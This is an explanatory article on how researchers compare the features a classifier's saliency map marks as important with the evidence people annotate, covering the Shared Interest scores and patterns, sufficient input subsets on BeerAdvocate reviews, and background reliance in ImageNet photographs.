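# When a classifier's important features differ from the evidence people identify

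## How a model's important features are compared with human evidence

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as labelling a photograph "beagle" or "streetcar". Most modern classifiers learn to do this from examples that people have labelled, rather than following a rule written by a programmer. Developers then test the model on other labelled examples and report the share it gets right, called its accuracy. Accuracy does not show which part of each input the model relied on. One model may label a photograph "beagle" because of the dog's head, and another because beagles in the training photographs usually stood on a lawn. If the test photographs show the same lawns, accuracy will not distinguish the two models.

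Researchers compare two sets of features. The salient set, S, contains the parts of the input that a scoring procedure rates as most important to the model's output. The annotated set, G (for "ground truth"), contains the parts that people marked as evidence for the label, or as the labelled object. Differences between the sets sometimes come from the model, and sometimes from the labels, the marking or the scoring procedure.

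### From scores to a salient set

A feature is one unit of the input, such as a pixel, a patch of neighbouring pixels, or a word. A saliency method scores how much each feature of an input matters to the model's output for that input. Common methods define "matters" differently.

The plain gradient method computes how much the output would change if a feature changed slightly. Grad-CAM computes gradients at the last convolutional layer of an image network. That layer represents the picture as a coarse grid, so Grad-CAM produces smooth regions with blurred edges. LIME hides random selections of patches, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear model whose weights are the patches' scores. Integrated Gradients, commonly used for text as well as images, adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input, such as a grey image, to the real one.

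Most software displays the scores as a heatmap over the image, and people judge by eye whether the highlighted region matches the object. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) tested how consistent these judgements are. Participants saw Grad-CAM maps drawn as a plain mask, contour lines or a heatmap, and said whether each map lined up with an object. The type of display affected their answers, and they accepted maps that extended past the object's edges more readily than maps that covered only part of it. An analyst who works by eye is therefore partly judging how the map is drawn, and can look at only a small share of a dataset with thousands of images.

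Counting the overlap avoids both problems, but it needs a definite set, and most saliency methods give every feature a score on a continuous scale. The analyst has to choose a cut-off. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, the work from which the scores and pattern names below come, used several:

- for plain gradients, they kept the pixels whose score lay more than one standard deviation above the mean for that image;
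- for LIME, they kept the five patches that did most to raise the model's score for its prediction;
- for text, they added words in order of importance until the model, given only those words, returned its original prediction with 85% confidence.

The rules for gradients and LIME use only the scores. The rule for text involves running the model again to check what it does with the chosen words. This difference affects what the pattern names can mean.

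### Where the annotated set comes from

G usually comes from markings that people made for another purpose. ImageNet is a collection of photographs that researchers use to train models to recognize 1,000 object categories. Some photographs come with a bounding box, a rectangle that an annotator drew around the labelled object, and G is the set of pixels inside it. In the skin-lesion images that Boggust and colleagues used, G is the area inside an outline of the lesion. In the beer reviews they used, from the website BeerAdvocate, annotators had marked which sentences concern aroma, appearance, palate or taste, and G includes every word of a marked sentence.

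These markings vary in how tightly they fit the evidence. A rectangle around a dog includes the grass between its legs, and a marked sentence includes "the" and "is" along with the words that express the opinion. An outline of a lesion excludes the surrounding skin. The same score therefore means something slightly different on each dataset.

Few datasets outside research have such markings, because they take time to make. An analyst can also mark a region by hand for a single question. In one of the prototypes that Boggust and colleagues built, the user brushes over part of a photograph, and the software returns the categories whose salient sets best match that region.

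### The three scores

Write |G| for the number of features in G, G ∩ S for the features in both sets, and G ∪ S for the features in at least one of them. The scores are

GTC = |G ∩ S| / |G|

SC = |G ∩ S| / |S|

IoU = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|

Ground truth coverage (GTC) is the share of the annotated set that is also salient, which is equivalent to recall. Saliency coverage (SC) is the share of the salient set that is also annotated, which is equivalent to precision. Intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index, measures how closely the two sets match. All three scores range from 0 to 1.

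Take a photograph in which the annotated object covers 40 pixels, and three salient sets that a saliency method might return:

| Salient set | Pixels in both sets | SC | GTC | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels, all inside G | 10 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80 pixels, including all of G | 40 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 20 pixels, 2 of them inside G | 2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.034 |

In the last row the two sets together hold 40 + 20 − 2 = 58 pixels, and 2/58 is about 0.034.

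None of the scores is much use alone. The conference version of the paper, *Shared Interest* (2022), by Boggust and colleagues, illustrates this with two diagrams. The IoU is 0.5 both when S is half of G and when S contains G and is twice its size. Only GTC and SC show that the salient set is too small in the first diagram and too large in the second. But a salient set of a single pixel inside the object gets the maximum SC of 1. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, acknowledge the same weakness in scores of their own, since a method that marked one pixel would score perfectly and explain nothing. GTC has the opposite weakness, because a salient set that covers the whole picture scores 1.

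Zhao and colleagues gave their participants three criteria for a good match: the salient region should cover most of the object, lie mostly within it, and include its most characteristic parts. GTC and SC correspond to the first two. None of the three metrics captures the last, because a pixel on a beagle's muzzle counts as much as a pixel on its flank.

### The eight patterns

Boggust and colleagues named eight patterns based on the scores and whether the prediction was correct. For models that predict a number, such as a beer rating on a scale from 0 to 1, they counted a prediction as correct if it came within 0.05 of the true value.

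| How S and G overlap | Published condition | Prediction correct | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same | IoU high | Human aligned | Confuser |
| S covers only part of G | SC high, GTC low | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| S lies mostly outside G | IoU low | Sufficient context | Distractor |
| S covers G and much besides | GTC high, SC low | Context dependent | Context confusion |

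A "confuser" is a single input on which the model gave the wrong answer although S and G nearly coincided. The word is easy to misread as "confounder", a term from statistics for a factor in how the data were produced, such as the hospital that took the images, that links an irrelevant feature to the label.

The researchers developed the list through repeated qualitative analysis. They sorted inputs by score, described what recurred, and then checked that the same groups appeared with other datasets and models. This supports the claim that the patterns are common enough to name, but the analysis doesn't provide a general estimate of how common each one is. Such an estimate would depend heavily on where the analyst draws the line between "high" and "low".

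### Why the definitions overlap

The three scores are tied together, and the tie exposes a problem in the published conditions. Let n be the number of features in both sets, and suppose it is not zero. Adding |G| and |S| counts the shared features twice, so

|G ∪ S| = |G| + |S| − n

Dividing every term by n gives

1/IoU = 1/GTC + 1/SC − 1

The last row of the worked table confirms it, since 1/0.05 + 1/0.1 − 1 = 20 + 10 − 1 = 29, and 1/29 is about 0.034.

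GTC and SC are at most 1, so 1/GTC and 1/SC are at least 1. IoU therefore can't exceed either GTC or SC. A high IoU guarantees that both are high, which distinguishes "human aligned" and "confuser" from the other patterns.

The categories overlap when IoU is low. A sufficient subset has low GTC by definition, and low GTC forces a low IoU however high SC is. When S lies wholly inside G, SC is 1 and IoU equals GTC. If the prediction was correct, the salient set of ten pixels therefore meets the conditions for both a sufficient subset (SC 1, GTC 0.25) and sufficient context (IoU 0.25). Context-dependent inputs also meet the condition for sufficient context, because low SC forces a low IoU too. Among the wrong predictions, every insufficient subset and every case of context confusion also meets the published condition for a distractor.

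The verbal definitions overlap and set no order of precedence, which can distort a count. An analyst who first labels all correct predictions with low IoU as "sufficient context" will include every photograph in which the model used a small part of the object, and will overstate how often the model used the background. Boggust and colleagues' descriptions of the term suggest a narrower meaning, in which the useful information lies outside the annotation. Using "sufficient context" and "distractor" only for inputs where SC and GTC are both low restores that meaning and removes the overlap.

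Some inputs may fit no pattern. If S and G each contain 40 pixels and share 20, then SC and GTC are both 0.5 and the IoU is 0.33. Boggust and colleagues set no universal boundary between high and low scores, and advise analysts to choose one based on the distribution of scores in their own data. The same photograph could therefore be assigned a different pattern in a different collection.

### A pattern name is not a test of sufficiency

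The label "sufficient subset" means that S covered a small part of the annotated evidence and little else, and that the prediction was correct. Despite its name, the label does not show that the features in S would have produced the prediction by themselves. Testing that requires an experiment on the model.

Masking tests whether the features in S are sufficient for the model's label. The analyst keeps those features, replaces all the others with something neutral, such as grey pixels or blank tokens, and runs the model again. If the model returns the same label with confidence above a chosen level, S is sufficient. Without this test, an analyst can wrongly infer sufficiency from the overlap scores. Suppose the ten highest-scoring pixels lie on a beagle's face, and several hundred pixels of lawn each score just under the cut-off. The overlap scores classify the photograph as a "sufficient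 subset", but the lawn pixels may together have determined the label, and with the lawn masked the model might return "basset". Likewise, in a "sufficient context" case, a high-scoring helmet or patch of snow may have produced the label only in combination with low-scoring pixels on the object itself.

Only some of the feature sets in *Shared Interest* had to be enough for the model to reach its prediction without the rest of the input. For the beer reviews, the selection rule added words until the model reached its prediction on those words alone. Sets from the search for sufficient input subsets (SIS) meet this requirement by definition, because the method looks for a minimal set of features that keeps the model's confidence above a threshold when all others are masked. The five LIME patches in the photographs did not have to meet it.

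So when the model gave a text the wrong rating, an "insufficient subset" of words was insufficient only for the true rating. The same words were still enough to produce the rating the model gave. Even when a subset passes a masking test, a different group of features in the same input might suffice equally well.

### What the cut-off and the method do to the scores

The choice of cut-off can change a photograph's category even when the model and saliency scores stay the same. In the earlier example with 40 annotated pixels, the ten highest-scoring pixels might all lie in G, as might 30 of the top 40 and 38 of the top 80. Keeping ten pixels then gives SC 1 and GTC 0.25. Keeping 40 gives 0.75 for both and an IoU of 0.6. Keeping 80 gives SC 0.48, GTC 0.95 and an IoU of 0.46. If the prediction was correct, the photograph is a sufficient subset at ten pixels, close to human aligned at 40, and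 context dependent at 80.

Boggust and colleagues say that if the annotated features are also the most salient ones, a stricter cut-off generally raises SC and lowers GTC and IoU. GTC can never rise when the cut-off tightens, because removing features from S cannot add any to the overlap. The rise in SC depends on the annotated features being the most salient. If a model's top-scoring pixels lie on the lawn instead, a stricter cut-off leaves S with a larger share of lawn, and SC falls. IoU falls once S is smaller than G, but while S still extends beyond the object, a stricter cut-off can raise it, as the step from 80 pixels to 40 does in the example. On vehicle photographs from ImageNet, Boggust and colleagues found that SC rose and GTC and IoU fell as they tightened the cut-off.

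Cut-offs that keep a fixed share of the features also distort GTC and SC when objects vary in size. Suppose the rule keeps the top 25% of pixels. If the object fills 80% of the frame, GTC cannot exceed 0.31, even for a model that used only the object. If the object fills 5%, SC cannot exceed 0.2. Boggust and colleagues therefore recommend such rules only where the annotated sets are of similar size, as in standardised medical images, and otherwise prefer thresholds based on the score values or on the model's behaviour. Their LIME examples keep five patches regardless of object size, so some of the same distortion probably affects them.

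The saliency method also affects the score. Plain gradients tend to give scattered specks, while Grad-CAM gives connected regions, which often score higher against a solid box or outline whether or not they describe the model better. A comparison of two models, or of two groups of images, is sound only if the analyst used the same saliency method and cut-off throughout. For example, an analyst can't rank two models by comparing an SC of 0.6 from Grad-CAM with an SC of 0.4 from plain gradients.

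### Object outlines and the evidence people use

The term "human aligned" fits only if G records the evidence a person would use, but bounding boxes and outlines record where the object is. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge this gap with two examples. A person may need only a dog's face to know that a picture contains a dog, but may need to see the hockey player or the rink to tell that a small black disc is a puck.

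If the dog's outline covers 40 pixels and its face covers 10 of them, a model whose salient set is exactly the face scores 0.25 on both GTC and IoU against the outline, and the photograph counts as a sufficient subset. The same salient set would score 1 on all three measures against the evidence the person actually used, which was the face. For the puck, a model that used both the disc and the rink would count as context dependent, even though a person might have used both too. A model that used only the disc would score perfectly, though it might be using less than a person needs.

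A low score can therefore occur when the model and the person agree closely, and a high score when they really differ. The problem is milder when annotators mark sentences. A salient set that omits "the" and "is" gets a lower GTC, even though no reader treats those words as evidence. This is one reason Boggust and colleagues suggest that a sufficient subset may indicate unnecessary material in the annotation. The error would be smaller if annotators recorded which features they needed for their decision, but this would take longer than drawing a box.

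### Four things a mismatch may indicate

Suppose a model labels a photograph "beagle", the salient set lies on the lawn, and G is a box around the dog. SC and GTC are then both close to zero, and at least four different faults could produce those values.

The difference may come from the dataset. If nearly every beagle in it stands on grass and few other animals do, a model can learn grass as a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in a dataset for reasons unrelated to the task. Wrong or ambiguous labels can also cause the difference, as can photographs that show several objects but have only one label. An analyst can check the data for these faults, for instance by counting how often grass and beagles appear together.

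The problem may instead be in the model. Even if the training photographs showed beagles indoors, on sand and in snow, the model may depend on grass more than the data justify. An analyst can test whether the model uses the lawn by replacing it with pavement in the photograph. If the answer changes, the model did use the lawn, but the test alone will not show whether this dependence came from the data or from the training procedure.

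Incomplete or mistaken annotations can produce the same low scores. The annotators' box may leave out a second beagle lying in the grass, or they may have marked only the object when a person would also have used its surroundings. Looking at the picture again is often enough to find out. A researcher who used Boggust and colleagues' tool to explore beer reviews found incomplete annotations that they had missed in earlier work on the same data.

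The remaining possibility is that the saliency method marked the lawn even though the model didn't use it. Ordinary data rarely reveal this error because nobody knows the model's true reasoning. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) avoids this problem by using data constructed so that the regions relevant to the prediction are known in advance. It scores each method by the IoU between the regions the method marks and the known ones, with 0.5 as a rough line between good and bad. The methods did reasonably well when the model's reasoning was simple but badly when it was complex, which is when an analyst most needs them.

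Fresz and colleagues faced the same ambiguity, but they didn't know how their models reasoned. They arranged four photographs in a two-by-two mosaic, two of them from a target category, and measured how much of the importance fell on those two. They point out that a low score could come from a good model with an unfaithful saliency method or from a poor model with a faithful one, so the scores have to be read together with the model's accuracy. None of the eight methods they tried did well on every measure and dataset, although they judged the models accurate enough to have learned relevant features. Accuracy narrows the possible explanations, but it doesn't show which features the model uses. If all the photographs of one category share a background that no other category has, the model can be accurate and the importance can fall on the right photographs even though the model is relying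 on the background.

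## Beer reviews: which words decide a rating

Visitors to the website BeerAdvocate review beers in a few sentences. They also rate each beer's appearance, aroma, palate (how it feels in the mouth) and taste from 0 to 5 stars, and give an overall rating. McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012), in *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*, gathered about 1.6 million of these reviews. Because each review comes with ratings, a model can learn to predict the stars for one aspect from the text without further labelling.

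McAuley and colleagues first hired workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to label sentences by aspect. The workers' labels matched the researchers' own only about 30% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.11. Kappa measures agreement, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then recruited two people who could answer questions about beer, and these two independently labelled the same 1,000 reviews with a kappa of 0.93. Their labels supply the annotated set, G, in the beer examples.

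Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, trained separate recurrent networks for aroma, appearance and palate. A recurrent network processes a text word by word and carries forward a numerical summary of the words so far. Each network's final output is a rating between 0 and 1, where 0.1 is half a star. There is no taste network because the prepared data they used left taste out.

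Boggust and colleagues reused these networks and counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of the actual rating, or a quarter of a star. On the annotated reviews, the aroma network's root-mean-square error was about 0.14, nearly three times that margin. A prediction counted as wrong in this task may therefore differ from the actual rating by only a modest amount.

### How the search for a sufficient subset works

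With only the words in a sufficient input subset (SIS) left unmasked, the model's output must still reach a chosen threshold. The beer networks output a rating rather than a confidence level, so Carter and colleagues applied the threshold to the rating. They counted a prediction of 0.85 or more as strongly positive and one of 0.45 or less as strongly negative. Reviews with predictions between those values get no subset.

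The network represents each word as a list of 100 numbers, and masking a word means replacing its list with the average over the whole vocabulary. Carter and colleagues also tried deleting the word or replacing its numbers with zeros, but these changes moved the predictions more, so they were less neutral. For a positive prediction, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the network once for each word in the review, with only that word masked. Permanently mask the word whose absence leaves the output highest.
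2. Repeat this with the remaining words until every word is masked, and record the order.
3. Restore the words in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the output reaches the threshold. The restored words form a sufficient subset.
4. Mask that subset in the original review and search the remaining words in the same way. Stop when they no longer reach the threshold.

This example uses an invented five-word review, "Smells wonderful. Tastes truly amazing.", and made-up outputs from an aroma network. The full review scores 0.95, a fully masked one scores 0.60, and the threshold is 0.85. Each number below is the network's output if the word at the top of that column is masked next.

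| Step | smells | wonderful | tastes | truly | amazing | Word masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | tastes |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.89 | – | 0.95 | 0.94 | truly |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.89 | – | – | 0.93 | amazing |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.64 | – | – | – | smells |
| 5 | – | 0.60 | – | – | – | wonderful |

"Wonderful" was removed last, so it is restored first. On its own, it gives an output of 0.81, which is too low. Restoring "smells" raises the output to 0.93, which is high enough, so the first subset is "smells wonderful".

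The search now masks those two words and starts again with "tastes truly amazing", which scores 0.86. Suppose the second pass masks "tastes", then "truly", then "amazing", and "amazing" alone scores 0.87. That passes the threshold, so "amazing" forms the second subset. The remaining words, "tastes truly", score only 0.58, so the search ends.

If the annotators marked the first sentence as the aroma sentence, the first subset matches G exactly and the second lies entirely outside it. Either subset is sufficient for the same prediction. An analyst who saw only the first subset could call the review human aligned, while one who saw only the second could call it a case of sufficient context.

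The example also shows that the search doesn't always find the smallest possible subset. "Amazing" alone would have been enough from the start, but the first pass returned two words. The procedure guarantees only that removing any single word from a subset would drop the output below the threshold. Guaranteeing the smallest subset would require checking a number of combinations that doubles with each word added to the review.

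Masking continues to the last word because the output can fall below the threshold and then rise again. Carter and colleagues show this with a handwritten digit, where stopping at the first fall would have kept many unnecessary pixels. Even this shortcut is slow, because one pass over a review of average length (145 words) takes more than 10,000 runs of the network. For images, which have far more features, *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) introduces a faster variant that masks many pixels at a time.

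### What the networks needed

The subsets were short, with a median length of 3.9% of the review for aroma (about six words in a review of average length), 2.6% for appearance and 2.4% for palate. Carter and colleagues also built subsets by adding words in the order given by Integrated Gradients until the output reached the same threshold. For aroma, these subsets had a median length of 7.7%, and the longest covered 90% of its review. A subset built this way can therefore include many words that aren't needed to reach the threshold.

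The researchers then tested the human evidence in the same way. They took reviews with high actual and predicted aroma ratings, masked everything except the sentences people had marked as describing aroma, and ran the network again. The prediction stayed at about 0.90 in one review but fell from 0.93 to 0.62 in another. Where the marked sentences preserved the prediction, the SIS words were more likely to lie inside them, with a correlation of 0.49. Carter and colleagues concluded that the network often based its rating on text outside the marked sentences.

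A large fall doesn't show that the annotators chose badly. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020), which examines evidence that people mark in texts, points out that sufficiency depends on the model being tested, and so questions using human markings as a gold standard for sufficiency. The test itself may also contribute to the fall, because the network learned from complete reviews and a text with nine-tenths of its words masked is unlike any of them.

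Across 7,000 test reviews, the single word "watery" was a sufficient subset for a low palate rating 302 times, and "thin" was 238 times. Both words describe how a beer feels in the mouth. "Beautiful" alone was sufficient for a high appearance rating 376 times, although the word could praise anything.

Carter and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, which detects short word patterns, on the same aroma task. Its predictions correlated with the reviewers' ratings almost as well as the recurrent network's (0.74 against 0.76 on the test reviews). But "delicious", a word about taste, was a sufficient subset 56 times for the convolutional network and never for the recurrent one. Subsets from one network usually fell short of the threshold in the other. The dataset made it possible to predict aroma from general praise, but how much a network did so depended on its design.

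### Three aroma predictions and their rival readings

Boggust and colleagues illustrate their patterns with individual aroma predictions. The highlighted words in these examples come from Integrated Gradients, so each set of words is sufficient for the network's output but may contain more words than necessary.

In the first review, the network predicted the aroma rating correctly, but the highlighted word, "zilch", described the taste. The paper classifies this as sufficient context. It suggests that reviewers' aroma ratings correlate with their other ratings, and that the network has overfitted to words about other aspects.

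But "zilch" could also describe an absent smell. If reviewers often use it that way, the network may have been right to associate the word with aroma, and wrong only in applying that association to a "zilch" in the sentence about taste. *Comparing Without Saying* (2026) found that comments on aroma and taste share words such as "malt", "hop" and "balanced", so the vocabulary doesn't separate the two cleanly.

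The second review rated the aroma 0.6, or three stars, but the network predicted 0.3. The highlighted words were "vague" and "odor". The same sentence mentioned "caramel malt" and "noble hops", which Boggust and colleagues regard as praise that probably helped raise the rating. They classify the case as an insufficient subset and suggest that the network relies too heavily on a few words.

However, the selection rule adds only words that favour the prediction. Words that pushed the rating upwards would be missing from the set even if the network had used them. The network may therefore have ignored "caramel malt", or it may have given it some weight but given "vague odor" more. The reviewer's rating may also be unreliable. In another example, the aroma sentence was clearly enthusiastic but the reviewer gave only three stars, which the paper attributes to an imprecise label.

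In the third review, the network gave a low aroma rating. The highlighted words were "metal", "corn" and "nothing awesome", all outside the aroma sentence, which described a "sweet malty lagery" smell. Boggust and colleagues call these words a distractor and suggest that the network was following the review's overall mood. "Nothing awesome" fits that explanation well, but "metal" and "corn" fit it less well because a beer can smell of either, and a network could learn to treat them as aroma faults without tracking the overall mood.

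An analyst could test these explanations by editing the reviews. If replacing "zilch" with "plenty" in the taste sentence changes the rating, the network uses that word. If general praise in the same place has a similar effect, the network responds to approval of any kind. If only words that can describe a smell have an effect, the network is assigning words to the wrong aspect.

### A session with one of the method's authors

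Boggust and colleagues also spent 45 minutes with a researcher who had helped develop the SIS method. They loaded the appearance reviews, the recurrent network's predictions and the SIS words into their prototype, which sorts reviews by score and by pattern, and the researcher led the exploration. In the original project, the SIS team had skimmed a long unsorted file of reviews.

Most reviews had high saliency coverage (SC), meaning that nearly all the SIS words lay inside the appearance sentences. The researcher found this reassuring and pointed to subsets with words such as "copper", "red" and "head" (the foam on a beer).

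SC measures only where the words are, though. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, who prepared the beer data, had called the same quantity "precision" in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016). Of the words their model selected for appearance, 96% were in appearance sentences, compared with 38% for an older linear model. Neither figure shows whether the selected words were specifically about appearance.

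The researcher found that the word "beautiful" alone was sufficient for some correct predictions, and objected that a positive word shouldn't be enough to separate appearance from other aspects. When "beautiful" appears in an appearance sentence, its SC is 1 and the review counts as a sufficient subset.

The objection is reasonable but not conclusive. "Beautiful" is a natural word for how a beer looks, and the network may have learned it from sentences about appearance. But reviewers also use the word more loosely. One reviewer quoted in *Multi-Dimensional Explanation of Target Variables from Documents* (2019) calls a beer "just beautiful stuff". An analyst could add that phrase to a review that criticizes the beer's colour and see whether the network's appearance rating rises.

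The SIS team's paper had already listed "beautiful" as the most frequent subset for a high appearance rating. The researcher told Boggust and colleagues that the team had noticed the network's reliance on general praise, but had not spotted particular words as quickly without the tool. The tool seems to have made a known problem easier to see here.

This session shows that one person who knew the data well could use the sorted scores to find faulty annotations they had missed before. It can't show how often other analysts would succeed, or how much of the benefit came from the scores rather than from a second look at the reviews. The participant had also helped to create the method, and the tool's developers ran the session, so a favourable verdict on the method or the tool is weak evidence. The developers' other session, with a dermatologist, also had only one participant. The software computed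 SC for the whole set, so the finding that most reviews had high SC doesn't depend on the participant.

### When the annotation is at fault

The researcher found the faulty annotations by looking at correct predictions whose SIS words all lay outside G. In some of these reviews, the annotators had missed text about appearance or marked it wrongly. The network had used appropriate evidence in those cases, and the low score came from errors in G.

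The labelling scheme makes some of these errors likely. McAuley and colleagues assumed that each sentence discusses one aspect, and gave it one label. But they also imagine a reviewer writing of "stale hops, but a velvety body", where "stale" describes the taste and "velvety" the palate. If that sentence is labelled "taste", a palate model that correctly relies on "velvety" gets an SC of zero. *Comparing Without Saying* reports that remarks on taste often share a sentence with remarks on aroma or palate. Lei and colleagues describe the labels as allowing several aspects per sentence, but the error would remain where an annotator recorded only the main one.

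Annotators can agree closely and still leave out relevant evidence. Two people who follow the same one-label rule can agree on "taste" every time while both omitting the palate. Low agreement causes a different problem. If researchers had used the Mechanical Turk labels, which had a kappa of 0.11, a network that relied on exactly the right words would still have seemed to rely on the wrong ones in many reviews.

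Some evidence is also too indirect to mark reliably. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) describes a review in which the reviewer only hinted at a mildly favourable view of the palate. Both models the paper compares chose the wrong sentences.

Searching for mismatches finds only some annotation errors. If the annotators overlooked a sentence and the network didn't use it either, S and G can still match, and the search then misses the error. The number of errors the researcher found is therefore not an estimate of how many the dataset contains. Estimating that would require re-reading a random sample of reviews, including ones where S and G match.

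### Why praise for one aspect predicts another

A beer that smells good usually tastes good too. McAuley and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.64 between pairs of ratings. If every aspect were simply good or bad, each half of the time, two aspects with that correlation would agree for 82% of beers. A model that interpreted the taste sentence perfectly, without using the aroma sentence, would therefore get the aroma right 82% of the time. General praise is also useful because it tends to accompany high ratings for everything.

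*Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time* (Plyler, Green and Chi, 2022) gives an example using two complaints. "No lacing" (no foam clinging to the glass) is about appearance, and "light bodied" is about palate. Both predict a low appearance rating, because beers that disappoint in one respect tend to disappoint in the other.

Lei and colleagues tried to weaken the correlations between ratings before training. For each aspect, they fitted a linear model that predicted its rating from the other four, including the overall rating, and kept the reviews with the largest prediction errors. That left about 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect. They excluded taste because its correlation with the overall rating was still above 0.5 after this selection.

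*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) treats the selected reviews as free of the original spurious correlations, but Lei and colleagues themselves call them only "less correlated".

This selection complicates the explanation of "zilch", because the aroma network was trained on reviews in which aroma was unusually hard to predict from the other ratings. Some correlation may have remained, or the network may not have reliably distinguished which aspect a shared word described. But the annotated reviews came from the full collection, where the usual correlations presumably hold. On those reviews, a network that treats a taste word as an aroma word will often still predict the right rating, and the result will count as sufficient context.

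To remove the correlation between aspects, Plyler and colleagues propose adding an altered copy of each review to the training data. A second model rewrites the text about the target aspect to express the opposite opinion, and they reverse the rating to match. For the invented review, this would add "Smells awful. Tastes truly amazing." with a low aroma rating. The taste sentence then appears once with a high aroma rating and once with a low one, so it no longer helps to predict aroma. The method requires finding the aroma text first, which correlated aspects make difficult.

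Whether the link should be broken depends on the model's purpose. McAuley and colleagues also wanted to fill in ratings that reviewers had left blank, and found that doing this well required modeling the relationships between aspects. Using "delicious" to estimate a missing aroma rating is sensible for that purpose, because people's taste and aroma ratings really are correlated. The same inference is a fault in a model meant to summarize what a reviewer wrote about the smell. If a review said that a beer smelled of wet cardboard but tasted delicious, the model's output could wrongly indicate that the reviewer liked the smell.

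## ImageNet photographs: object parts, backgrounds and wrong objects

A classifier can choose the right label by using something that tends to accompany the evidence. For example, it might use praise for a beer's smell to predict that a review praises the taste, or tracks to identify a streetcar. This is easier to test with photographs than with reviews, because a researcher can cut out an object and paste it into another scene.

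Boggust and colleagues examined ImageNet photographs of dogs and vehicles. They used a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network, already trained on all 1,000 ImageNet categories. G is the area inside each photograph's bounding box, and S is the five patches LIME ranked highest for the predicted category, based on 1,000 partly hidden versions of the photograph.

As in the beer examples, S contains only evidence for the network's answer. Five patches may cover only a corner of a large object, even if the network used the whole object.

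### A tyre, a helmet and a set of tracks

Boggust and colleagues use a photograph of a trailer truck to illustrate human alignment. The network labelled the truck correctly, and the five patches covered almost every pixel in its bounding box. The other correctly labelled examples they give are less straightforward.

In a photograph of a tractor, the salient region is a tyre, so the case is classed as a sufficient subset. A large, deeply ridged tyre is good evidence for a tractor when a hedge hides the rest, but poor evidence in a tyre dealer's yard or on another farm machine with similar wheels. Boggust and colleagues warn that relying on the tyre alone may not generalize. But the five-patch limit may have left out the bonnet and the cab, so the example doesn't show that the tyre is necessary for the prediction. Hiding the tyre and running the network again would show whether the rest of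 the tractor is enough.

In a photograph of a snowmobile, the salient region is a helmet, and the example counts as sufficient context. Snowmobile riders often wear helmets, so a helmet in the snow is a reasonable clue if the machine is blurred or half hidden. A network that depended on the helmet would miss a snowmobile parked without a rider, and might mistake a motorcyclist in winter for one. Boggust and colleagues say that this model would not be robust in real life. The photograph alone doesn't establish that, because the helmet may have raised the score of a label that the network would have chosen anyway. A better check, which they also suggest, is to look at more photographs of snowmobiles and helmets to see whether the network depends on the two appearing together.

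The streetcar photograph is context dependent, since S covers both the streetcar and the tracks. Using the tracks is easier to defend than using the helmet, because a streetcar can't run without tracks and they help distinguish it from a bus. But tracks would be misleading evidence in a photograph of a bus on a street with rails, and they would be missing from a photograph of a streetcar in a museum hall.

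A network that relies on context may therefore miss an object when its usual surroundings are absent, or predict the object when only the surroundings are present. A saliency map of a photograph that contains both the object and its surroundings can't reveal these errors, so researchers have to alter the photograph or find others in which one appears without the other.

### Moving objects to other backgrounds

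*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-9, which sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad categories (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), with 450 test photographs in each. Boggust and colleagues took their dog and vehicle photographs from this collection.

Xiao and colleagues cut each object out of its photograph with an algorithm called GrabCut and pasted it onto a background from another photograph. In the Mixed-Same set, the new background comes from the same category, so a dog might move from one lawn to another. In Mixed-Rand, it comes from a random category, so the dog might appear in an underwater scene. Pasting can leave rough edges in both sets, so the difference in accuracy between them, called the background gap, largely isolates the effect of the background's category.

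| Network | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |
| ResNet-50 trained on the nine categories | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points |

The first network has the same design as the one Boggust and colleagues used. Its accuracy is 19.9 points lower on Mixed-Rand than on the original photographs, and 13.9 points of that drop occur even on Mixed-Same, where the background fits the category. Without Mixed-Same, an analyst might attribute the whole drop to misleading backgrounds.

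Across all the networks in the study, the gap was 6 to 14 points for those trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for those trained only on the nine categories. Xiao and colleagues tried to explain the difference but left the question open, because training on finer categories reduced the gap by only 2.3 points and training on more photographs hardly changed it.

They also trained networks on photographs with the objects removed. These networks chose the right category 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The backgrounds in the dataset therefore carry a lot of information about the labels, and the gap shows that networks trained on complete photographs use some of it.

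Xiao and colleagues also found that, for 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a network predict the background's category. This is a worst-case figure because they searched many backgrounds for each object. Even the most effective insect background made the network predict "insect" for only 52% of the objects that weren't insects.

They also estimate that a network trained on the original photographs needs the background to classify about 35% of them correctly. They counted the photographs that the network classified correctly in the original but wrongly in Mixed-Rand. The count has no Mixed-Same control, so the pasting itself may have caused some of the errors.

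Xiao and colleagues also trained a network on Mixed-Rand photographs, where the background gives no information about the label. It scored 17.3 points higher on the Mixed-Rand test than a network trained on the original photographs, but did less well on ordinary photographs. The researchers show saliency maps of both networks for two photographs, and the Mixed-Rand network's maps highlight more of the object. These maps agree with the test results, but two photographs are too few to establish that saliency maps usually agree with such tests.

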